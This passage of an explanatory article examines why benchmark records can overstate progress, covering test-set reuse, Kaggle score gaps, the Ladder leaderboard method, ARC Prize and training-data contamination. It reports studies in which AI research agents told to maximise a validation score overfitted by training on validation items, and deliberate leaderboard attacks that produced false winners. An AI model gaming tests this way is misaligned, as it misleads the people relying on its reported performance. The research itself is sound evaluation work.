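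Another possible cause is that many photographs show more than one thing. ImageNet accepts only one label per image, so a model can correctly name an object in the photograph and still get no credit. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, had people relabel all 10,000 new images and found that 47.9% had at least two valid labels. That figure cannot explain the fall in accuracy without a comparable one for the original images. An earlier study they cite, based on a sample of 1,000 images, found shares of 30.0% for the original set and 34.4% for the new one. Even if models got every multi-label image wrong and every other image right, this difference would lower accuracy by only 4.4 points.

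### Kaggle's public and private scores

New images always differ somewhat from old ones. The competition platform Kaggle avoids this problem by randomly splitting each test set in two. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, while their scores on the private part stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. If participants overfit to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

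In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two points, and it was positive about as often as negative. Five had larger gaps, with public scores higher than private ones. Of those five, three had very small test sets, one had data from only seven people, and one had a split that was not properly random.

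Large test sets explain part of this stability. The most popular accuracy competition, on predicting voting outcomes, drew 35,247 submissions, which Kaggle scored on 249,344 public items. The standard error on that many items is at most 0.1 percentage points. If all the submissions had been equally good, with independent errors, the top score would have exceeded the true accuracy by about 0.4 points. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

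The top tenth of submissions showed more signs of overfitting. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, they scored about one point higher on the public items than on the private ones. With 59,657 public items, picking the top tenth of equally good submissions would produce a gap of less than 0.4 points even if their errors were independent. Mild overfitting may have caused the rest.

In a speech-recognition competition, by contrast, the top submissions scored about one point higher on the private items than on the public ones. There were only 3,171 public items, so by chance they may have been slightly harder for every submission. Such a difference in difficulty can hide selection bias from anyone who compares only the average public and private scores.

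Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank. When hundreds of submissions have almost the same score, small random differences can move one of them by many places without any overfitting. For the same reason, a record score may not come from the best model, even if the competition's scores are accurate to within half a point.

### What happens when everyone tunes on the test set

Developers normally choose a model's hyperparameters, such as how fast it learns, by trying several settings on a separate validation set. Using the test set for this breaks a textbook rule, but several widely used programs do it anyway. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the harm by deliberately tuning on the test set.

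The study used five datasets: CIFAR-10, a set of artificial signals called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks. For each dataset, it divided the data at random 30 times and trained eight types of model on each division, with 30 random settings per type. This gave 7,200 trained models per dataset and 36,000 in all. The study then compared the setting that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

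The table shows how much tuning on the test set raised the average test scores of the eight types. The last two columns give the number of types that overtook another, first when only the overtaking type was tuned on the test set, and then when all eight were.

| Dataset | Gain in test score, points | Overtook another: one tuned on test | Overtook another: all tuned on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 3 | 0 |
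| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 1.26–2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 0.99–1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 0.20–0.85 | 4 | 1 |

In 35 of the 40 combinations of model type and dataset, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When all eight model types had the same advantage, the best one stayed the best on every dataset. The only two changes in ranking were swaps between adjacent types whose scores were already too close to separate.

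Tuning on the test set is a more serious problem for records when only one model benefits from it. On MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC, the second-best model type would have taken first place if only its developers had tuned on the test set. The wrong model can therefore hold the record on a leaderboard where only some entries were tuned this way, even though the gains are small.

The stable rankings are also averages over 30 divisions of the data, while a real leaderboard uses one. Within a single division, tuning every model on the test set reversed between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models on average. But the rankings from two divisions with no test tuning differed in 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. The choice of test items therefore affected the order more than test tuning did.

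Fregonara and colleagues tried settings at random. A developer who uses each score to choose the next setting could overfit more. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied this kind of adaptive search with AI agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. One agent repeatedly trained models and saw their scores on a validation set, which stood in for the reused test set. Another program then summarised the agent's best strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent received only this summary and the training data, and tried to match the first agent's result.

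Across eight datasets, 32-token summaries were mostly enough for a fresh agent to reproduce the improvement. A summary that short can hold little detail about particular items, so most of the improvement must have come from general choices, such as the type of network and the training schedule. Agents overfitted when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short summary.

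The experiment supports the idea that ordinary research overfits little because successful methods are simple to describe. The formal guarantee is much weaker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 50,000 validation items, it allows an error of about six points for a 32-token summary. Bertran and colleagues call this bound loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense.

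### Rankings as the product of a benchmark

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes a benchmark as a contest in which researchers may use the training set however they like and the results are ranked on the test set. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that these rankings, rather than the scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. As evidence, Hardt cites the dataset ImageNot, which researchers designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era network designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

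Hardt does not expect the same stability from benchmarks for language models. Developers train these models on different data, so a weaker model may be better prepared for the test. Many of these benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and with some ways of combining them, irrelevant entries can determine which model ranks first.

For example, suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2.00 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this, because a model's score does not depend on which other models are tested.

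An average score can still conceal how a model won. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards covering language, images, video, speech, tables of data and time series. For each pair among the top 20 models (14 on two of the leaderboards), Oh asked whether the one with the better average also passed three tests:

- Its average lead was more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
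- It won on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the order required removing more than 20% of the tasks, starting with those most favourable to the winner.

The share of pairs in which the winner failed at least one test ranged from 39% on a version of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to 75% on a time-series benchmark. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where records are set. The failure rate was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57.

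These failures do not all mean that the ranking was wrong. A model can have the best true average while losing on most tasks, if it wins the others by a wide margin. For someone who needs the best average, it is still the right choice. Oh objects to calling such a model "state of the art", which suggests that it is better on every task.

Some leads are also too small to be reliable. The top two models on the MMLU leaderboard were 0.07 percentage points apart, or about ten of the benchmark's 14,042 questions. If their errors correlate at 0.6, as on ImageNet, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25 points for scores between 85% and 90%. A different sample of questions could easily have given the other model the record.

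### Counting records and reading their values

If the ImageNet models had been equally good and their scores had differed only by luck, their ranking on the new images would have been unrelated to their ranking on the old ones. The two rankings match closely, which is strong evidence of drift, meaning that later models really were better. The number of records on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 mainly reflects this improvement, and test-set reuse alone is no reason to discount it.

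The record values need more caution. The model with the best ImageNet score, 82.9%, scored only 72.2% on new photographs collected in a careful attempt to match the originals. A one-point increase in the record also doesn't mean that the best available model has improved by one point, because both the old and new records include some selection bias.

That bias can also hide real progress. Suppose the 100 equally good models from the earlier example, each with a true accuracy of 80%, have set a record on 1,000 items, and a new model has a true accuracy of 82%. If errors are independent, the record is about 83.2%, and the new model has only about a one in five chance of beating it. If errors correlate at 0.75, its chance is nearly three in four, because the record is less inflated and the new model benefits from the same easy items as the old ones.

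Reusing a test set therefore helps in comparing models. If two models with 80% accuracy were tested on separate sets of 1,000 items, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 1.8 points. If they were tested on the same items and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the standard error would be 1.1 points. Even then, beating the record by half a point would be weak evidence that the new model is better.

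## Hidden test sets with public scores: when developers react to results

Anyone could download the images in ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Many newer benchmarks keep their items secret and publish only the scores, which helps keep the items out of training data. Secrecy does not make the scores independent, though, because each score reveals a little about the items, and a developer who uses that information to build the next model fits the model to that particular test set.

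Suppose a test has 100 hidden yes/no questions. A participant who has never read them submits random answers and scores about 50%. The participant then changes one answer at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. After 101 submissions, the participant knows every answer. About 51 of those submissions set records, about ten times the 5.2 that the independent-draws model predicts. The participant would still score only about 50% on new questions.

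Reusing a test set without adapting to its scores left the record rate at 1/n. But under adaptive reuse, each model depends on earlier scores, which depend on the test set. The results are then no longer exchangeable, because a submission that builds on the tenth score could not have come first.

### 100 tasks and 10,000 scores

ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule. ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs a yearly competition on hidden puzzles. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) notes that the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores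 on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and that they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

Even if developers did not react to their scores, luck could greatly inflate the best of so many scores on so few tasks. Suppose all 10,000 entries had a true accuracy of 50% and made their errors independently. The standard error on 100 tasks is 5 points, and the best of 10,000 normal draws is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score would be about 69%, or 19 points too high. For comparison, the best private score rose by 22.5 points during the 2024 competition, from 33% to 55.5%.

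Selection alone could not do much more than this. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove a limit for any t models that developers choose without reference to the test set, however much the models differ or resemble each other. On n items, the expected best score exceeds the best true accuracy by at most

√(ln(2t) / 2n)

For 10,000 models and 100 tasks, this is 22 points.

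The real bias was probably well below that limit, because the entries differed in ability and used some of the same methods. If true accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, the selection bias of the record would fall from 19 to about 9 points. If the entries' errors also correlated at 0.6, as on ImageNet, it would fall to about 4 points.

Adaptation has the opposite effect, because teams saw their scores and could choose among versions of their programs by how well each did on these 100 tasks. How much this raised the record cannot be determined from the published total. Teams could not have recovered the answers by changing them one at a time, since a random change to a grid almost never produces the correct grid.

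### What ARC Prize changed

ARC Prize replaced the old test with ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version's two hidden sets of 120 tasks. Teams see their scores on the semi-private set during the competition, while the fully private set determines the final result. The 2025 competition drew 15,154 entries, about 50% more than the number of scores reported on the old private set, but teams could react only to the semi-private scores. The winner scored 24.03% on the fully private set.

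*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the best private score was 91.25%, and four teams had passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Selection cannot explain this 67-point rise, because Allouah and Duchi's limit for 120 tasks is 25 points even with a million entries.

The private set matters more for entries near the 85% threshold. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports that one system's best submission scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. At that score, the standard error on 120 tasks is about 3 points, so luck and picking the best submission could easily account for the margin above 85%.

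A second hidden set does not help if the public and private tasks are too similar. Chollet and colleagues argue that a model trained on enough public tasks can overfit to the style of puzzle without seeing a private one. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning included the colours that ARC uses for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They could not tell whether this overfitting was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

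Commercial models raise a further difficulty because ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks to the developers' servers. In its testing policy, ARC Prize prohibits developers from retaining the data and tells them not to expect repeated evaluations for improving a model. It also plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores to detect overfitting, since a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. The gap will also narrow without a leak once both scores approach 100%.

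ARC Prize accepts a new outside score on ARC-AGI-2 only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points of each other. This is strict for such a small test. If a system solves half the tasks, its score on a random draw of 120 has a standard error of 4.6 points. Many honest submissions would therefore fail unless ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets very closely.

Developers react to published scores. ARC-AGI-3, launched by ARC Prize in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules the player must discover. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommended letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize now reports results that use such developer-designed memory features separately from results in its standard setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%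 on the semi-private games in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the developer's features.

OpenAI made its change in reaction to a score, but the change probably involved little overfitting, because two general settings can hold almost no information about particular games. A developer who tried hundreds of small changes and kept every one that raised the score would be much more likely to overfit.

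### How many items a reused test needs

If developers choose k models before anyone scores them, the number of items needed to keep every score within ε of the true accuracy, with probability 1 − δ, is at most

n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

To keep the error to at most 5 points with 95% probability, a test set needs about 2,600 items for 10,000 models and 3,500 for a million. The requirement grows slowly because it increases only with the logarithm of k.

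*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2015) gives methods for accurately answering a long series of questions from one sample when each question may depend on earlier answers. According to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), the method with the strongest guarantee takes too long to compute, and a faster one has an error that grows roughly as the fifth root of the number of questions. Other researchers showed that, under an assumption about computational hardness, no fast method can give useful answers to many more than n² adaptively chosen questions from a sample of n data points.

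Differential privacy is an important tool in this field. The organiser adds a small random error to each answer, so that replacing any one test item would hardly change the probabilities of the answers the developer might see. The developer then learns little about any single item and cannot fit a model closely to it. Allouah and Duchi restate the key theorem, which Bassily and colleagues proved in 2016: if the answers are private in this sense and close to the scores on the test set, they are also close to the true accuracies.

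### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoided the hardness result by asking for less. A leaderboard does not need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Their method, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and keeps a displayed best score.
2. When a new model arrives, the organiser scores it on the hidden test set without showing the result.
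3. If the new score exceeds the displayed best by more than one step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and displays it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old best again.

For example, if the displayed best is 80%, a model that scores 80.7% leaves it unchanged, but one that scores 81.4% raises it to 81%.

To measure the benefit, Blum and Hardt devised what they call a boosting attack on a yes/no test. A participant submits many sheets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and builds a final sheet from the majority answer of the kept sheets on each item. Each kept sheet is only slightly better than chance on the test set, but the vote combines these small advantages. With k sheets and n items, the final score exceeds 50% by on the order of √(k/n).

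With 1,000 random sheets and 4,000 items, the best sheet would score about 52.6% by luck alone, and the majority vote would score about 61%. Both would score 50% on fresh items, so reacting to the scores makes the overstatement about four times as large.

Under the Ladder, the participant learns at most which sheets set records. Random sheets are independent draws, so record theory applies directly. Ignoring ties, the expected number of records in 1,000 sheets is 7.5. A majority vote among seven or eight record sheets would score only about 53%, hardly better than the best single sheet. Blum and Hardt argue similarly that each new best makes the next one less likely, so the number of releases grows only as the logarithm of k.

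That logarithm assumes that the answer sheets are independent. A participant who changes one answer at a time sets a record with about half of all submissions, so showing only records would not stop this attack. The ladder stops it by requiring each released score to beat the last by at least one step. With two-point steps, there can be only about 50 releases, whatever the participant submits. On a 100-item test, changing a single answer moves the score by at most one point, so it would never trigger a release.

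The general proof counts the possible histories of releases. The participant learns about the test set only from the releases, so when there are few of them, there are few possible histories, and each leads to one next submission. The models that could ever be submitted therefore form a finite list that does not depend on the test set, and the formula for models chosen in advance applies to the whole list. The resulting error is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3). No method can do better than order (log k / n)^(1/2), even for models fixed in advance.

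The list can still be enormous. For 10,000 submissions and five-point steps, the proof requires about 60,000 items to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the displayed best is within 10 points of the truth, so it would have given no useful guarantee for ARC-AGI's 100 tasks.

In practice, the Ladder withholds little useful information. Blum and Hardt wrote a version that sets the step size automatically, requiring a new model to beat the old best by one standard error of the difference between them. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the top ten changed places only slightly. They also used the private data to compare the ten submissions with the best public scores. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

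The guarantee weakens if one participant uses several accounts, each with its own ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed can grow in proportion to the number of accounts. This is a realistic concern. Cioppa and colleagues quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a competition on dental scans, who found accounts with identical scores across many categories and test cases. The account holders did not reply to questions, and the organisers removed the duplicates.

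The Ladder may also explain why ordinary reuse of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 caused so little overfitting, even though their leaderboards did not use it. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best in effect follow the same rule.

### Agents that saw one bit per model

Bertran and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment with AI research agents on their eight datasets. An agent learned only whether its latest model had set a record on the validation set, not the model's score, so it received one bit of feedback per model. Blum and Hardt's version requires a new record to win by a minimum margin. Here any improvement counted as a record, but the run ended after 50 models or seven records, whichever came first.

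The error bound again comes from counting histories. The first model always sets a record, so at that point there is only one possible history. By the seventh record, the other six could have come at any of 49 positions, which allows about 14 million histories. If N is the number of possible histories, the error is at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Bertran and colleagues divided a 5% chance of failure equally among the seven records, so δ is 0.05/7. With 5,000 validation items, the bound is 2.4 points at the first record and 4.7 points at the seventh. The limit of seven records allows for chance variation, since the independent-draws model predicts 4.5 records in 50 attempts.

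On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores. On the five classification datasets, the gap between validation and held-out accuracy was at most 1.9 points, which was within the bounds. With 100 test items instead of 5,000, the same bounds would be 17 and 33 points, too wide to confirm most improvements.

The agents may have needed so little feedback because good methods can be described briefly. Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang developed this idea in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). They imagine describing a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the reused test set. If b bits are enough to describe the model, it is one of at most 2ᵇ that b bits could specify, so when b is small, the model cannot have absorbed much information about particular test items.

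In Bertran and colleagues' experiment with short summaries, the fresh agent serves as this referee. Given 32 tokens, it came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. One language-model training recipe with about 30 non-standard choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at eight, when the summary no longer included the batch size and other settings. Without a summary, fresh agents only matched the original agent's first attempt, so the few tokens did carry useful information.

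Compression can also expose overfitting. In the runs where agents had the validation items, they overfitted at 38 of 102 checkpoints. For several tasks, the researchers had made memorisation more rewarding by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries could not reproduce any of the 38 inflated results. They also failed to reproduce the results at six of the other 64 checkpoints, which would be false alarms.

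Compression therefore detects strong overfitting well. But many of these agents overfitted by training directly on the validation items, which a hidden test set prevents. These results show less about how well compression detects the slower kind of overfitting, in which developers learn only from scores.

### More rankings, more records

The argument for the Ladder assumes that a benchmark has a single ranking. Many language model benchmarks publish a separate score for each task, and users with different needs weight the tasks differently. Each weighting produces its own ranking and record holder.

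Suppose model A scores 90% on task one and 10% on task two, and model B then scores 60% on both. With equal weights, B sets a record with an average of 60%, compared with A's 50%. Model C then scores 10% on task one and 90% on task two. Its average is 50%, but it sets a record for anyone who cares mainly about task two. All three models have led some ranking, so each could influence later work.

Record theory can estimate how quickly such results accumulate. A model is undominated in a group if no other model in the group beats it on every task. Suppose there are two tasks, all models are equally good, and luck on one task is independent of luck on the other. If n models are sorted from best to worst on task one, the ith is undominated exactly when it is the best of the first i on task two, which has probability 1/i. The expected number of undominated models is therefore the harmonic sum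 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The newest model is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so its chance of being undominated is this sum divided by n, compared with a 1/n chance of setting a record on a single task.

Among 1,000 models, about 7.5 are expected to set a record on a single task. With two tasks, about 29 are expected to be undominated on arrival, meaning that no earlier model beats them on every task, and with five tasks the number is about 270. Developers would therefore get this kind of feedback much more often with several rankings than with one. Real models' luck is correlated across tasks, which would make the two-task and five-task numbers smaller.

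Allouah and Duchi calculated how many test items are needed in the worst case, where developers can choose each model in response to earlier feedback and users can weight the criteria in any way. For a fixed number of criteria, the requirement grows as the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, as it does for models chosen in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the requirement grows as √k. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies the logarithm by 1.5 but the square root by 10. The theory gives these growth rates but not the number of items a particular benchmark needs.

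The requirement still grows as √k if the benchmark hides the scores and reveals only the name of an approximately best model for each set of weights. Letting users compare models only on one criterion at a time helps more, because the requirement then grows as √k only if the number of criteria is comparable to k.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a program that sends each question to one of two existing models, in this case at random. The attacker received feedback on the routers, selected some, and built a final router that followed their majority vote on each question.

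In one version of the attack, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, it saw the task scores of every router that no earlier submission dominated. The attacker submitted 2,048 routers on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. In each of 250 trials, Allouah and Duchi measured the largest gap between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. They reported the 90th percentile of these gaps. They counted a false winner when the final router ranked first against the original models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

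| Benchmark | Score gap, task scores shown | Score gap, overall records only | False-winner rate, task scores shown | False-winner rate, overall records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 1.00 | 0.61 |
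| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 0.95 | 0.49 |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. Showing task scores made the attack more successful on every benchmark, but showing only overall records still produced a false winner in more than half the trials on three of the four benchmarks. Random routers would set only about 11 records in 32,768 submissions, so a little feedback can be enough to take first place when the leading models are close.

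Requiring a minimum improvement of half a point on HELM Capabilities reduced the false-winner rate to 67% with task scores and to 8% with overall records only. Larger margins reduced false winners further but can hide real improvements.

These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. Developers do not normally submit tens of thousands of random routers, but they can find the task with the lowest score and work on it, which is a reaction to several criteria at once. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' study had only one score to improve, so their success with one-bit feedback does not rule this problem out.

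### Testing ordinary development

According to Allouah and Duchi, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guide later models and check whether the gains persist on fresh items from the same source. Benchmark organizers could run the second check routinely by splitting their hidden items into public and private sets, as Kaggle does.

Selecting the highest score inflates the record holder's result but not the average of all submissions, so the average gap between public and private scores would show whether developers are adapting to the public scores. If they are overfitting, the average gap should grow with the number of scores a team has already seen. Otherwise, it should reflect only a difference in difficulty between the two test sets and stay the same throughout the competition, apart from chance.

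Organisers could also run an experiment that randomly assigns teams to see one bit of feedback, an overall score or a score for each task. If Allouah and Duchi's attacks resemble ordinary development, the teams with task scores should have the largest gaps between public and private scores. If Bertran and colleagues' agents resemble it more closely, the gaps should be small in all three groups, and the teams that saw only one bit should build models about as good as the other teams'.

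## GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified: when test items enter training

Developers who see only the scores on a hidden test learn about its items slowly, but a model can learn items directly if they are on the web, because companies train language models on web text. This is a risk for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Both benchmarks are public and were standard measures of progress for years.

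A benchmark can influence training in three ways:

- **Exact copies.** The training data contain test items word for word, often with their answers.
- **Near-copies.** The data contain the same problem in other words or with other numbers. Some near-copies are rewritten versions produced by another model, and others come from people who happened to write the same problem.
- **Task training.** The data contain no test items but many examples of the same kind of task, such as multiple-choice questions.

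Exact copies and near-copies are contamination. Task training is not, but it can raise scores just as much.

### How memorised items produce records

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the test items, which it always gets right, and has a true accuracy of p on the rest. Its expected score is

score = c + (1 − c)p

If a model's true accuracy is p = 60% and it has memorised c = 20% of the test items, its score is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%. Memorisation adds only 8 points, because the model would have solved 60% of the memorised items anyway, but it still outscores an uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 65%.

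Suppose that c starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points with each generation of models, while p stays at 60%, so the tenth model is no better than the first. The expected score rises by 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 points, per generation. On a test with 1,000 items, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two successive generations could easily be chance. Over ten generations, however, the nine steps add up to 18 points. If there is one model per generation and errors are independent, eight or nine of the ten models would be expected to set a record, compared with 2.9 under the independent-draws model.

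If c then stays at 45%, every later model has an expected score of 78%. Records depend on luck again, as if the tenth model were the first. The eleventh model has slightly less than a one in two chance of setting a record, and the twelfth slightly less than one in three. The next ten generations set about two records in total, all at scores that no model could have reached by ability alone.

We can estimate c by comparing the original score with the score on a fresh test set, but not from the original score alone. The comparison works if the items in both sets are equally difficult and memorisation is the only cause of any difference between the scores. The fresh score then estimates p, and c is (original score − fresh score) / (1 − p).

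### A new test to match GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues built such a test set, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote all the problems without language models, after seeing three GSM8K examples of the required difficulty. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after a second person independently solved each one, and 1,375 remained after a quality audit. The researchers then discarded more problems to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

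They checked the match in several ways. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in a set with four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. For a model with about 80% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain an 8-point drop. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models had a gap, while the leading models had little or none.

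One possible reason follows from the formula. Phi-2 lost 6 points and solved just over half of the new problems. If its true accuracy was 55%, it had memorised about 6/45, or 13%, of the old ones. A model with a true accuracy of 95% that had memorised the same share would lose only 0.7 points, too little to detect. So a small gap in a strong model is not evidence that its training data were clean. Zhang and colleagues also thought that strong models had probably learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

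Memorisation does not explain all the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained with feedback on each step of its reasoning, had one of the largest gaps although it gave the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems or kept whichever version of a model scored best on benchmarks.

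*Excess Separability* (2026) adds that the new problems may be harder in some way that nobody controlled for. That could explain part of the gap, but not why models with similar GSM8K scores did so differently on the new problems. Among models that scored above 70% on GSM8K, some did slightly better on the new problems and others did much worse.

### New numbers in old problems

Researchers can also replace test items by changing their details. Mirzadeh and colleagues built the GSM-Symbolic benchmark by generating 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with different names and numbers. They reported lower scores on the new versions across 25 models and concluded that the models did not really reason.

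Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Their analysis did not treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. If there were no real effect, we would expect about one of the 20 models to pass the 5% threshold by chance, so eight suggests a real effect in some of them. But all the models answered the same questions, so false positives would tend to occur together.

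The new versions also contained larger numbers. After the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For five of the eight, it also disappeared under all four alternative prompts they tried. They found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, for which reliance on patterns learned in training was the only explanation left.

These results weaken the evidence for widespread memorisation but do not rule it out. With only 100 original questions, a drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. Larger numbers are less of a problem for GSM1k, because its makers matched the size of its answers to those in GSM8K.

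### Near-copies that filters miss

Developers usually try to remove test items from their training data by searching for shared strings of words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for matches that such searches miss. They searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3, covering all the data from its later training stages and 1% of the much larger initial collection. A program found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they posed the same problem or supplied the idea needed to solve it.

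They found near-copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. They applied the filters that several AI companies had described. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces near-copies, and none removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP ones. One of Olmo's datasets also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

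Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by splitting each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuning Olmo 3 on copies of one half. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised set of examples. The third benchmark, MuSR, consists of reasoning problems told as stories. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Training data | Gain on the copied half | Gain on the other half |
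|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | exact or near-copies | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP | exact copies | 17 | 2 |
| MBPP | near-copies | 9 | 7 |

The simple formula fails in most of these cases because it assumes that memorising some items has no effect on the others. On MuSR, the model improved just as much on the half of the items it had not seen, so someone who compared the two halves would conclude that nothing had leaked.

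A contamination test that compares scores on seen and unseen questions understates the inflation if training on the seen questions also raises scores on the unseen ones. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) deliberately trained models on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and held out the other 659. This split avoids having to match old problems with new ones, but the gain can still spread to the held-out half. A fresh test set in the same style, such as GSM1k, can miss the gain for the same reason.

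A different benchmark of the same ability is a better check, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that the gains mostly did not carry over to such benchmarks. For MuSR, however, their comparison test was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored only 28%, while guessing would score about 24%. A test that hard might not show a real improvement.

They also tried a more realistic amount of contamination, with four near-copies of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They copied 125 MuSR items, which made 500 near-copies, or 5% of the data. Scores on the other half of MuSR were 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. Olmo's own data contained no near-copies of MuSR items, so this result shows what contamination at that rate could do, not how much any published MuSR score is inflated.

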